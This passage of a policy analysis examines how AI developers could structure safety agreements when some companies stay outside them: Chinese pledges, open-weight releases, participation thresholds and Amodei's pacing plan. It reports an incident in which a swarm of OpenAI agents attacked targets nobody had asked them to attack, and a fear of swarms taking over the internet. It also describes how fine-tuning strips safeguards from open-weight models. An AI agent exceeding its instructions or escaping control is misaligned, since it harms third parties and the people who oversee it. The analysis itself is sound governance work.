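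Direct talks with the United States have moved faster. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Within a week, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American announcement. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), nearly match, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council called it "AI". The difference is probably only in wording,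 since Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI.

The channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers use in a crisis. In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It would carry warnings about accidents, and neither government has presented it as a way to check whether companies keep their promises. The dialogue could be more useful to someone drafting an agreement. Bessent said on 10 November that it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). If the two governments agreed on such an assessment, companies in both countries could produce the same kind of evidence.

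### Could the pledge count towards a threshold?

An agreement could treat a developer as having joined if it has made an equivalent promise elsewhere, so Chinese companies would not need to sign a foreign text. But the agreement could then take effect because of promises that the companies don't keep.

The eight-developer example shows how much signatories could lose this way. Suppose the threshold is eight, and three of the developers are Chinese companies that offer a parallel pledge instead of signing. If their pledge is genuine, all eight adopt the practice and each gets 4.5. If it is empty, the other five are bound while the three carry on as before. When each adopter loses 0.25 to each outsider, the five still get 0.75 each, while the three get 6.25 each. When the loss is 1, each of the five ends up 1.5 worse off than with no agreement.

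If the only alternative is no agreement, the five signatories can work out how confident they need to be that the parallel pledge is genuine. At a loss of 0.25, they should accept it however doubtful it is, because they gain either way. At a loss of 1, they should accept it only if the chance that it is genuine is above 25 percent, and at a loss of 2, only if that chance is above 50 percent. These thresholds assume that the signatories cannot withdraw once they discover the truth. The evidence needed for recognition therefore depends on the practice, and a pledge to slow down requires stronger evidence than a pledge to publish safety measures.

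The drafter should compare the two pledges duty by duty. The December 2024 text could already count towards duties to appoint a safety lead, test models before release and disclose safety measures. It could not count towards a promise to withhold a dangerous model or a duty to leave a model's reasoning ungraded. The Seoul commitments do not contain the latter duty either. AIIA would have to add such a clause, and companies would have to sign it. The July 2025 revision shows that Chinese institutions can expand the text within months, but it added no duty as demanding as these, and no companies signed it.

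CAICT itself says that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. This is easy to fix for some duties. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, so an outside evaluator can run the same tests on those models as on American ones, as Shanghai AI Lab in China has already done. But tests on a finished model cannot show whether its developer graded the model's reasoning during training, or whether the company has a more capable unreleased model. Checking those duties would require access to company records in both countries.

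Someone would have to be entitled to judge whether companies comply. CAICT knows the signatories best, but it wrote the pledge and belongs to a ministry that also promotes the industry, so American companies would be unlikely to accept its judgment. CnAISDA is better known abroad, but in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. Elmgren and colleagues describe it as a platform for engagement, not supervision, and the Carnegie Endowment questions how much influence it has inside China. Chinese companies would be just as unlikely to accept an American institute. Cooperation also carries risks. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, a founding member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist, which does not forbid non-commercial contact but probably discourages it.

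An evaluator in a third country is more promising. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has run a pilot, which CAICT cites with approval, in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under one framework and published reports. The developers could appoint a similar panel, with members acceptable to both sides, and agree that a parallel pledge counts only if the panel certifies it. Doubts about whether a pledge qualifies would then delay the agreement instead of leaving some developers bound alone.

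### The sceptical and hopeful readings

Even a well-matched text would achieve little if Chinese companies signed it for show. Sceptics can point out that none of the Chinese Seoul signatories kept the promise to publish a framework, and that the domestic pledge leaves out the one obligation that could force a company to give up a product. Elmgren and colleagues conclude that frontier safety is a secondary priority in China, behind development and economic growth. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. On this reading, the pledges are diplomacy, and recognising them would let Chinese companies benefit from an agreement without taking on its burdens.

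Earlier Chinese pledges give some reason to hope that the December 2024 commitments will lead to regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an industry self-discipline pledge. Singer says that their work became the foundation for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 commitments developed in the same way, they would become stronger than a voluntary Western pledge and would apply to companies that never signed, perhaps including Moonshot. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also showed some sign of concern by signing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight companies for signatures and found none from the leaders of the other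 seven, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The sceptics have the better case about the pledge as it stands, but the optimists are right that the ministry could change it. Because the ministry backs both the alliance and the think tank, Chinese companies would probably accept or refuse a burdensome clause together, and the ministry could in effect veto it for all of them. A drafter would do better to seek the ministry's support early than to collect signatures company by company.

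If that support came, the two sides could keep separate texts and link them. Both texts would contain the same burdensome duty. They would take effect on the same date, once the panel had certified that enough developers had signed one or the other, so neither group would have to take on the duty before the other.

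## Developers outside the agreement who release open weights

Linking a Chinese pledge to a Western one would still leave some developers outside, and many of them would publish their models' weights. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, observe that the top American models are mostly closed while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open. Amazon, which is outside the White House accord, is an exception and published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. An outside developer that releases its weights creates problems that a closed one does not, and it can do less to fix them if it joins later.

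### What changes when the weights are public

A closed developer keeps its model on computers it controls, so even if it is outside the agreement today, it can later change or withdraw the model or ban abusive customers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model and run it on private systems that nobody monitors.

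The date of joining therefore matters more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. A closed developer that joins after two years outside can make all its current models comply, whereas an open-weight developer can only make promises about its next model, while copies of the earlier ones stay in circulation. A drafter has more to gain by approaching an open-weight developer before a major release than after.

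Other people can also remove the model's safeguards. Closed developers run filters and monitoring alongside their models, but these aren't included when weights are released. The safeguards that remain are mostly trained behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that these are much easier to remove from open-weight models. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, is often enough. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

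Few people need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that one professional team can strip them and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which, as a leading open-weight developer, is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

An agreement among developers does not bind the people who download a model. A signatory can enforce terms of use on its customers, but nobody has a list of the people who download a non-signatory's open weights. A threshold set at a number of developers, such as eight, leaves out the unknown number of people who may modify a single developer's model.

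The contrast with closed models is only partial. Users can sometimes get harmful answers from a closed model despite its safeguards, and Tse and colleagues note that paid fine-tuning services can override those safeguards. The largest open-weight models also take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

### Training and publishing are separate decisions

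A developer can use the costly practice in training whether or not it publishes the weights. OpenAI did both with its gpt-oss models, and a closed developer might do neither. An open-weight developer could therefore accept a duty about training and continue to publish its models.

The choice between banning open release and regulating training matters most for Chinese companies. Lim and Wen report that in July 2026 Xi Jinping committed China to open-source models and to providing AI as an "international public good". Chinese companies would have to act against their government's policy to comply with a ban on open release, but not to comply with an agreement about training.

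How much an open-weight developer's signature achieves depends on the practice:

| Practice | Can an open-weight developer do it? | What happens after release |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the reasoning ungraded | Yes | The original model keeps the benefit, but others can retrain copies |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Yes | Much of the benefit lasts |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Others can often undo it with little effort |
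| Testing before release | Yes | The results may not hold for modified copies |
| Monitoring users and banning abusers | Only on its own service | It has no control over copies |

Tse and colleagues consider measures taken before the weights exist the most durable, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give a filtered model the missing information, and researchers do not yet know exactly which material produces which abilities.

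The value of a safeguard in an open-weight model also depends on who would want to remove it. People who strip out a model's refusals usually want the harmful answers, so refusals fail with the users they were meant to stop. Readable reasoning helps whoever runs a model notice when it misbehaves, so honest users have good reason to keep it. Some will still damage it, by accident or because grading the reasoning improves results. But for keeping reasoning readable, an open-weight developer's signature is probably worth nearly as much as a closed developer's.

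Tse and colleagues' framework reflects a similar distinction. It leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. This position is convenient for Z.ai, and very capable open models are recent, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

Developers can also offer a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI began hosting its newest model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. An agreement could require a longer interval so that outside evaluators can test the model before its weights are released. An open-weight developer would find this much easier to accept than a ban.

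### How far behind open-weight models are

An outsider's release may be harmless if its model is far enough behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

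A gap measured this way grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. The measure is also backward-looking. By December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368, and the 93-day gap does not indicate how long Moonshot will need to gain the remaining 31 points.

The size of the gap depends on the test. Willison reported in October that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and three below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks that predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

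In cybersecurity, the gap looks longer than Kimi's three months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an Epoch AI index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October 2026 and gives an average gap of four months on Epoch AI's general index, as of May.

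AISI had earlier put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, using DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attempt long attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attacks, though AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests and models, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. A few months can amount to a big difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

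Unreleased models make all these figures less certain. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would put them further ahead than they appear. Outsiders have unreleased models too. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level, and must have had the model for some time before.

The relevant date depends on the harm. Someone who wants to strip a model's safeguards has to wait until its weights are released. A race between developers depends on the best model each has inside the company, which no public test measures. The gap between those internal models limits how far signatories can slow down without falling behind.

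### When one outsider undoes an agreement

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several ways in which individual efforts combine into a shared benefit. Economists had usually assumed that the efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the benefit depends only on the smallest effort. AI risks include some where efforts add up and some where the weakest-link rule applies.

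The total risk of an accident is roughly the sum of each developer's risk. Suppose, using invented odds, that each of eight developers has an independent 2 percent chance per year of accidentally causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 14.9 percent. If six of them adopt a practice that cuts their own chance to 0.5 percent, the total falls to 6.8 percent. If all eight adopt it, the total falls to 3.9 percent. Six signatories therefore achieve about three quarters of the possible reduction, so the agreement is well worth having without the other two.

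Deliberate misuse can be a weakest-link problem. An attacker who needs a capable model without safeguards will look for the least protected one, and eight unprotected models are hardly more useful to the attacker than one. To keep the numbers comparable, suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 14.9 percent if any developer leaves its model unprotected and 3.9 percent if none does.

| Developers that adopt the practice | Yearly risk if harms add up | Yearly risk under the weakest-link rule |
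|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 6 | 6.8% | 14.9% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 14.9% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Under the weakest-link rule, a single outside developer defeats the agreement if its model is capable enough to do the harm and attackers can use it without safeguards. A careless closed developer could meet both conditions, but it could also fix its safeguards later. An open-weight developer may meet them even if it was careful, because others can remove the safeguards it built in.

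Few real harms fit either column exactly. Some attackers lack the skill or the computers to run a large open-weight model, so each well-protected closed model still stops some of them.

Something close to the weakest-link case happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it could build cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that about five months later anyone could get similar abilities from GLM-5.3, whose safeguards they found easy to bypass. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But an Epoch AI study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), also found that GLM-5.3 could cheaply carry out a serious attack on a popular web browser.

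According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Tse and colleagues write that it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. These precautions gave defenders some warning, but they could not protect the model once it was public.

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting such abilities to well-meaning users was no longer possible. Uren was right about the trend but understated the value of delay. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. One developer's restraint gave people several months, which were useful because they used that time to fix vulnerabilities.

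The weakest-link rule also changes the incentive to join. In the earlier eight-developer example, adopting the practice lowers each developer's payoff by 3.5, and adoption by all eight raises it by 8. If the benefit arrives only when all eight adopt, a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of a free ride, and one that joins gets 4.5. The other seven would each lose 3.5 by continuing without it, so their threat to stop is believable. Hirshleifer likewise found that people come closer to the ideal under this rule than when efforts add up.

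This helps only if every developer gains by joining. To prevent misuse, an open-weight developer might have to withhold its weights, which could cost it far more than joining costs its closed rivals. If its cost is above 8, it will refuse to join, and the others will have no reason to act.

### If the trailing models are too weak

Developers outside the agreement are less of a problem if their models cannot cause the harm. In the accident example, if two of the eight developers have models that are too weak to cause an accident, the risk before any agreement is 11.4 percent. The other six can cut it to 3.0 percent by themselves, and signatures from the two would not reduce it further. The six could also get the full benefit alone under the weakest-link rule.

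The protection lasts only until developers outside the agreement catch up. If their models become dangerous six months into the year, the risk of accidents for that year is 4.9 percent. If this happens after three months, the risk is 5.9 percent. Protection against misuse ends on the day they release the weights.

A drafter should therefore consider what an outsider's model can do, as well as how far it trails the frontier. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity but could still do serious harm. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier, partly because a release adds little danger if people can already get the same abilities cheaply elsewhere. This reasoning fails when the alternatives are closed models with working safeguards, which are much less useful to an attacker.

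### The case for open weights

An agreement that treated every open release as a breach would give up the benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings and check its developer's claims. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, is impossible without the weights. Users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and defenders can adapt a model to protect their systems. Tse and colleagues also argue that openness spreads the ability to build, study and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies.

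The argument about power is especially strong for open weights. Companies that agree on how everyone should train and release models may also profit from having fewer competitors. A downloadable model gives customers an alternative that no provider can later change or take away.

Z.ai has a commercial interest in making this case, but AISI, which warns about the dangers, accepts much of it. Vetted researchers can do much of the outside scrutiny under controlled access, which Tse and colleagues recommend for models of intermediate risk. Controlled access does much less to reduce concentrated power, because the developer still decides who can use the model. Spreading power more widely is the hardest benefit of open release to preserve when a model is dangerous in the wrong hands.

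### Whether a threshold should count these developers

If the duty concerns training or testing, open-weight developers should count toward the threshold like any others, since they would be making the same commitment. Excluding them would make the threshold easier to meet, but it would give up safety improvements they could make without changing how they release models.

If the duty is meant to prevent misuse, one capable developer outside the agreement can defeat it by releasing open weights, however many closed developers sign. A threshold based on the number of signatories or their share of chips could be met while attackers could still download a capable model. The agreement would have to require the participation of every developer whose open models could enable the harm, which would give each of them a veto over whether the duty takes effect. If one of them is certain to refuse, signatories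 should not take on a burdensome duty in the hope of preventing that misuse entirely. They can still use the time before a capable open model is released to strengthen defences.

If no open-weight model is capable enough to be dangerous yet, the agreement can start without those developers. It should then specify a capability level at which the parties must try to bring them in. Anyone can test a published model against that level, including copies modified to remove the safeguards. But nobody can recall a published model that exceeds it, so the level has to be set well below the point where models become dangerous. The margin also has to allow time for negotiation, since companies took about two months to negotiate even the undemanding Dumfries House Principles, and an open-weight developer may be only three months behind.

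## What signatories owe while others stay outside

Some developers will probably not join an agreement when it opens for signature, and a few may stay out for years. The drafter has to decide what signatories owe in the meantime. Signatories could owe nothing until enough developers have joined and then take on all their duties at once, they could start with lighter duties, or they could take on more duties as others join. The agreement can also let signatories suspend a duty if members leave or if an outsider's models become too capable.

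### Before the threshold is met

If signatories owe nothing until the threshold is met, none of them risks being the only one to slow down. But in the meantime, a signatory could rush through a training run that the agreement would have delayed, or drop a safeguard it already uses.

Treaty law has a partial remedy. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while waiting for it to take effect. Companies would have to write their own version, which could be more precise. For example, it could say that from the day a company signs, it may not weaken any safeguard the agreement covers. This standstill needs an end date, perhaps a year after the first signature, so that one developer's refusal to join can't bind the signatories indefinitely.

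Signatories can go further by accepting lighter duties in the interim. The most useful are those the full agreement will need anyway, such as admitting outside evaluators, logging chip use and reporting accidents.

The lighter version could become permanent if it benefits holdouts too much. In the eight-developer example, each developer that adopts the full practice bears a burden of 3.5 and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1. Under a threshold of eight, the last developer to join gets a net benefit of 4.5. Suppose the other seven have already adopted a lighter version. If each adopter then gives everyone 0.3, the holdout gets 2.1 without joining, so it would still rather join. If each gives everyone 0.7, the holdout gets 4.9 and stays out. The dividing line is 4.5/7, so the interim duties should deliver less than about 64 percent of the full practice's benefit.

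### Duties that grow with membership

The same reasoning can set what signatories owe at each level of membership. Suppose they can adopt part of a practice, with costs and benefits shrinking in proportion. For each number of members, there is then a largest share they can adopt without making the next developer prefer to stay out.

| Members | Largest share of the full practice | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
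|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 37.5% | 0.94 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 64% | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 100% | 4.5 | – |

At these shares, an outsider gets exactly what it would get by joining, so the drafter should set the duties slightly lower. The duties have to start low and rise steeply as membership grows. A simpler rule, under which members adopt seven eighths of the practice when seven of the eight developers have joined, would fail because a developer that left the full group would get 6.1 instead of 4.5. Competition lowers the limits further. If each full adopter loses 0.25 to each outsider, seven members can adopt only 51 percent of the practice before the eighth developer prefers to stay out.

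If one developer never joins, this schedule still gives the other seven something, whereas a strict threshold of eight gives them nothing. It also makes their restraint more believable. Under the strict threshold, each of the seven could gain 3.5 by abandoning the rules and going ahead without the eighth. Under the schedule, each could gain only 1.25 by doing so, because each already earns 2.25.

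A graduated clause can give members a reason to encourage others to join or to keep them out. A member that finds the full practice unusually burdensome may try to exclude the last outsider, for example by insisting on terms the outsider cannot accept. An independent body that admits developers on fixed terms would make this harder. The schedule also suits only practices that can be adopted to varying degrees. A company can wait two weeks or two months before using a new model, but grading part of a model's reasoning may do as much damage as grading all of it.

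### Exceptions the companies have already written

Some companies already state in their safety frameworks what they owe when a rival is less careful. Anthropic's framework is the most detailed. In March 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

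The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It then makes three promises that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic has to believe | What it then owes |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
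| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

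The table does not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases like this. The second promise therefore works like a participation threshold that requires every relevant competitor, but there is no list of those competitors and no outside judge. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

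Some duties remain even then. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical and biological weapons. If it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish four things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
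- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and one other officer can approve the report. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve it.

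These are good disclosure rules that a drafter could copy, but their weakness is that Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the loss of hard barriers to release but thought it more honest to drop them openly than to break them later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports an initially negative reaction but notes that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

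OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a narrower exception. If OpenAI confirmed that a rival had released a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, it could lower its own safeguards for that capability. It could do so only if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said more loosely that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month had a similar effect because it defined danger by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally capable release could take a Meta model below the limit.

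Companies often revise these texts, so a drafter should treat the 2025 clauses as templates, not as current promises. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's 2025 clause is the best one to copy because it required evidence, public notice and a minimum level of protection. But it tied that minimum to the least careful rival, which might have almost no safeguards, so an agreement should set a fixed minimum instead.

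Anthropic's policy also recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers from stealing a model, but says that developers under a credible industry-wide regime need not treat one another as threats. Each signatory would therefore spend less on guarding against other developers as more of them joined.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to begin before everyone had joined. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12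 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
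3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. The second step resembles a threshold agreement, but Amodei did not say how many companies would have to join. For the third, he set out several levels of agreement, which ABC News lists in order of difficulty. The most feasible would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

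The other large American labs responded within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of these posts set a speed or a date, but Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and said it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI began the first phase with four organisations on 16 November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. So admitting evaluators, the part of the plan that required little time, spread to a major rival in about two months without a participation threshold.

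David Sacks, the former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries with no such concerns catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". These objections conflict, because if unilateral restraint would give China the lead, a company's refusal to go first is not good evidence of bad faith. But the challenge is fair for measures a company can take without losing its lead.

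Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized the plan for trusting the industry to regulate itself. Karpf argued that every proposal benefited Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that the company could revise any proposal that got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argued that evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the company if they were paid far less than the staff beside them, and would depend on the same funders if they were paid as much.

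OpenAI's protocols address part of this criticism by including cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, but they do not provide the government enforcement that Karpf considers essential. An agreement could help somewhat by having signatories pay evaluators from a common fund and barring any company from dismissing its own evaluators. Karpf's point about revision also supports a jointly written text, because a company can amend its own policy more easily than a contract with its rivals.

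### How long a lead lasts

Amodei accepted that outsiders limit how far democracies can slow AI development alone. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if democracies slowed by more than American companies' lead over China and other authoritarian states, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

The limit can be calculated. Let L be the signatories' lead, the number of months an outsider needs to reach their present capability. Let s be the signatories' speed as a fraction of the outsider's. Each month the outsider makes one month of progress and the signatories make s, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s. It lasts

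L/(1 − s) months.

If the signatories start 3 months ahead (L = 3) and progress at 75% of the outsider's speed (s = 0.75), their lead lasts 12 months. In that time the outsider makes 12 months of progress, and the signatories make 9 on top of the 3 they started with. If L is 6 and s is unchanged, the lead lasts 24 months.

| Signatories' speed | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
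| 0 (a full stop) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0.9 | 30 months | 60 months |

The total delay before an outsider catches up is L, whatever speed the signatories choose, so the longer periods in the lower rows do not mean more delay. With L at 3 and s at 0.75, the signatories take 12 months to reach a level that they would have reached in 9 at the outsider's speed. They would have had the same three-month delay if they had stopped completely for three months and then resumed. But a gentle slowdown gives them longer to notice that the lead is shrinking and to negotiate with the outsider.

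This is a problem for Amodei's plan. Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. On those figures, democracies acting alone could gain a year at best. Most of the extra time Amodei hopes for would have to come from China slowing down too, or from measures that lengthen the lead, such as the export controls he supports.

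The calculation assumes that the signatories would otherwise move at the outsider's speed. If they normally move faster, they can slow down to match the outsider and keep their lead indefinitely. It also assumes constant speeds. If AI is increasingly building its successors, an outsider that keeps going at full speed may accelerate, and the lead would run out sooner.

The largest uncertainty is L. The gaps measured for open-weight models differ by several months between tests, and at s = 0.75, each month of error in L changes the result by four months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capability Amodei's lead refers to, how large it is and how long it would last. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. A clause that protects "the lead" therefore has to name a capability and a test. Bauschard also warns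 that China could respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting before the lead became permanent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less worried about the limit, arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

### When outsiders learn from signatories

An outsider's speed can depend on what signatories do, although the discussion so far has assumed it does not. An outsider can study a signatory's published methods, train on its models' answers, or use those models to write code. If signatories slow down, the outsider has less to learn from.

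Suppose a fraction k of the outsider's progress comes from the signatories' work, and shrinks in proportion when they slow down. The outsider's speed falls from 1 to 1 − k(1 − s), and the lead now lasts

L/[(1 − k)(1 − s)] months.

Slowing down first is less worrying if the outsider's progress depends on the signatories. If half of that progress comes from them, a three-month lead at s = 0.75 lasts 24 months instead of 12, and the total delay doubles to six months. If all of it does, the outsider never catches up.

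Signatories might also speed the outsider up if they slow their research but publish more or sell access more widely. If the outsider's speed rises to 1.25 while theirs is 0.75, a three-month lead lasts only six months. If they withhold models and the outsider's speed falls to 0.85, the lead lasts 30 months. These speeds are invented, but they show that a small change in the outsider's speed can greatly change how long the lead lasts, because the lead shrinks at the difference between two similar speeds.

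A duty to slow down should specify what signatories may release while it applies. Anthropic has urged democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Withholding methods that make models more capable fits that advice, but withholding safety research would leave outsiders less able to train their own models carefully. Withholding products also costs signatories revenue, and their customers may move to outsiders. Outsiders can learn from what signatories release, but they have less left to copy as the gap narrows, so this helps them catch up more than it helps them pull ahead.

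### When to suspend a duty

A suspension clause lets signatories speed up before an outsider overtakes them, and it should take effect while they still have some of their lead. If signatories have a six-month lead, move at three quarters of the outsider's speed and want to keep two months in reserve, they can continue at that pace for 16 months. If their lead is actually four months, they can continue for only eight. The clause should therefore depend on regular measurements of the lead rather than on a date fixed at the start.

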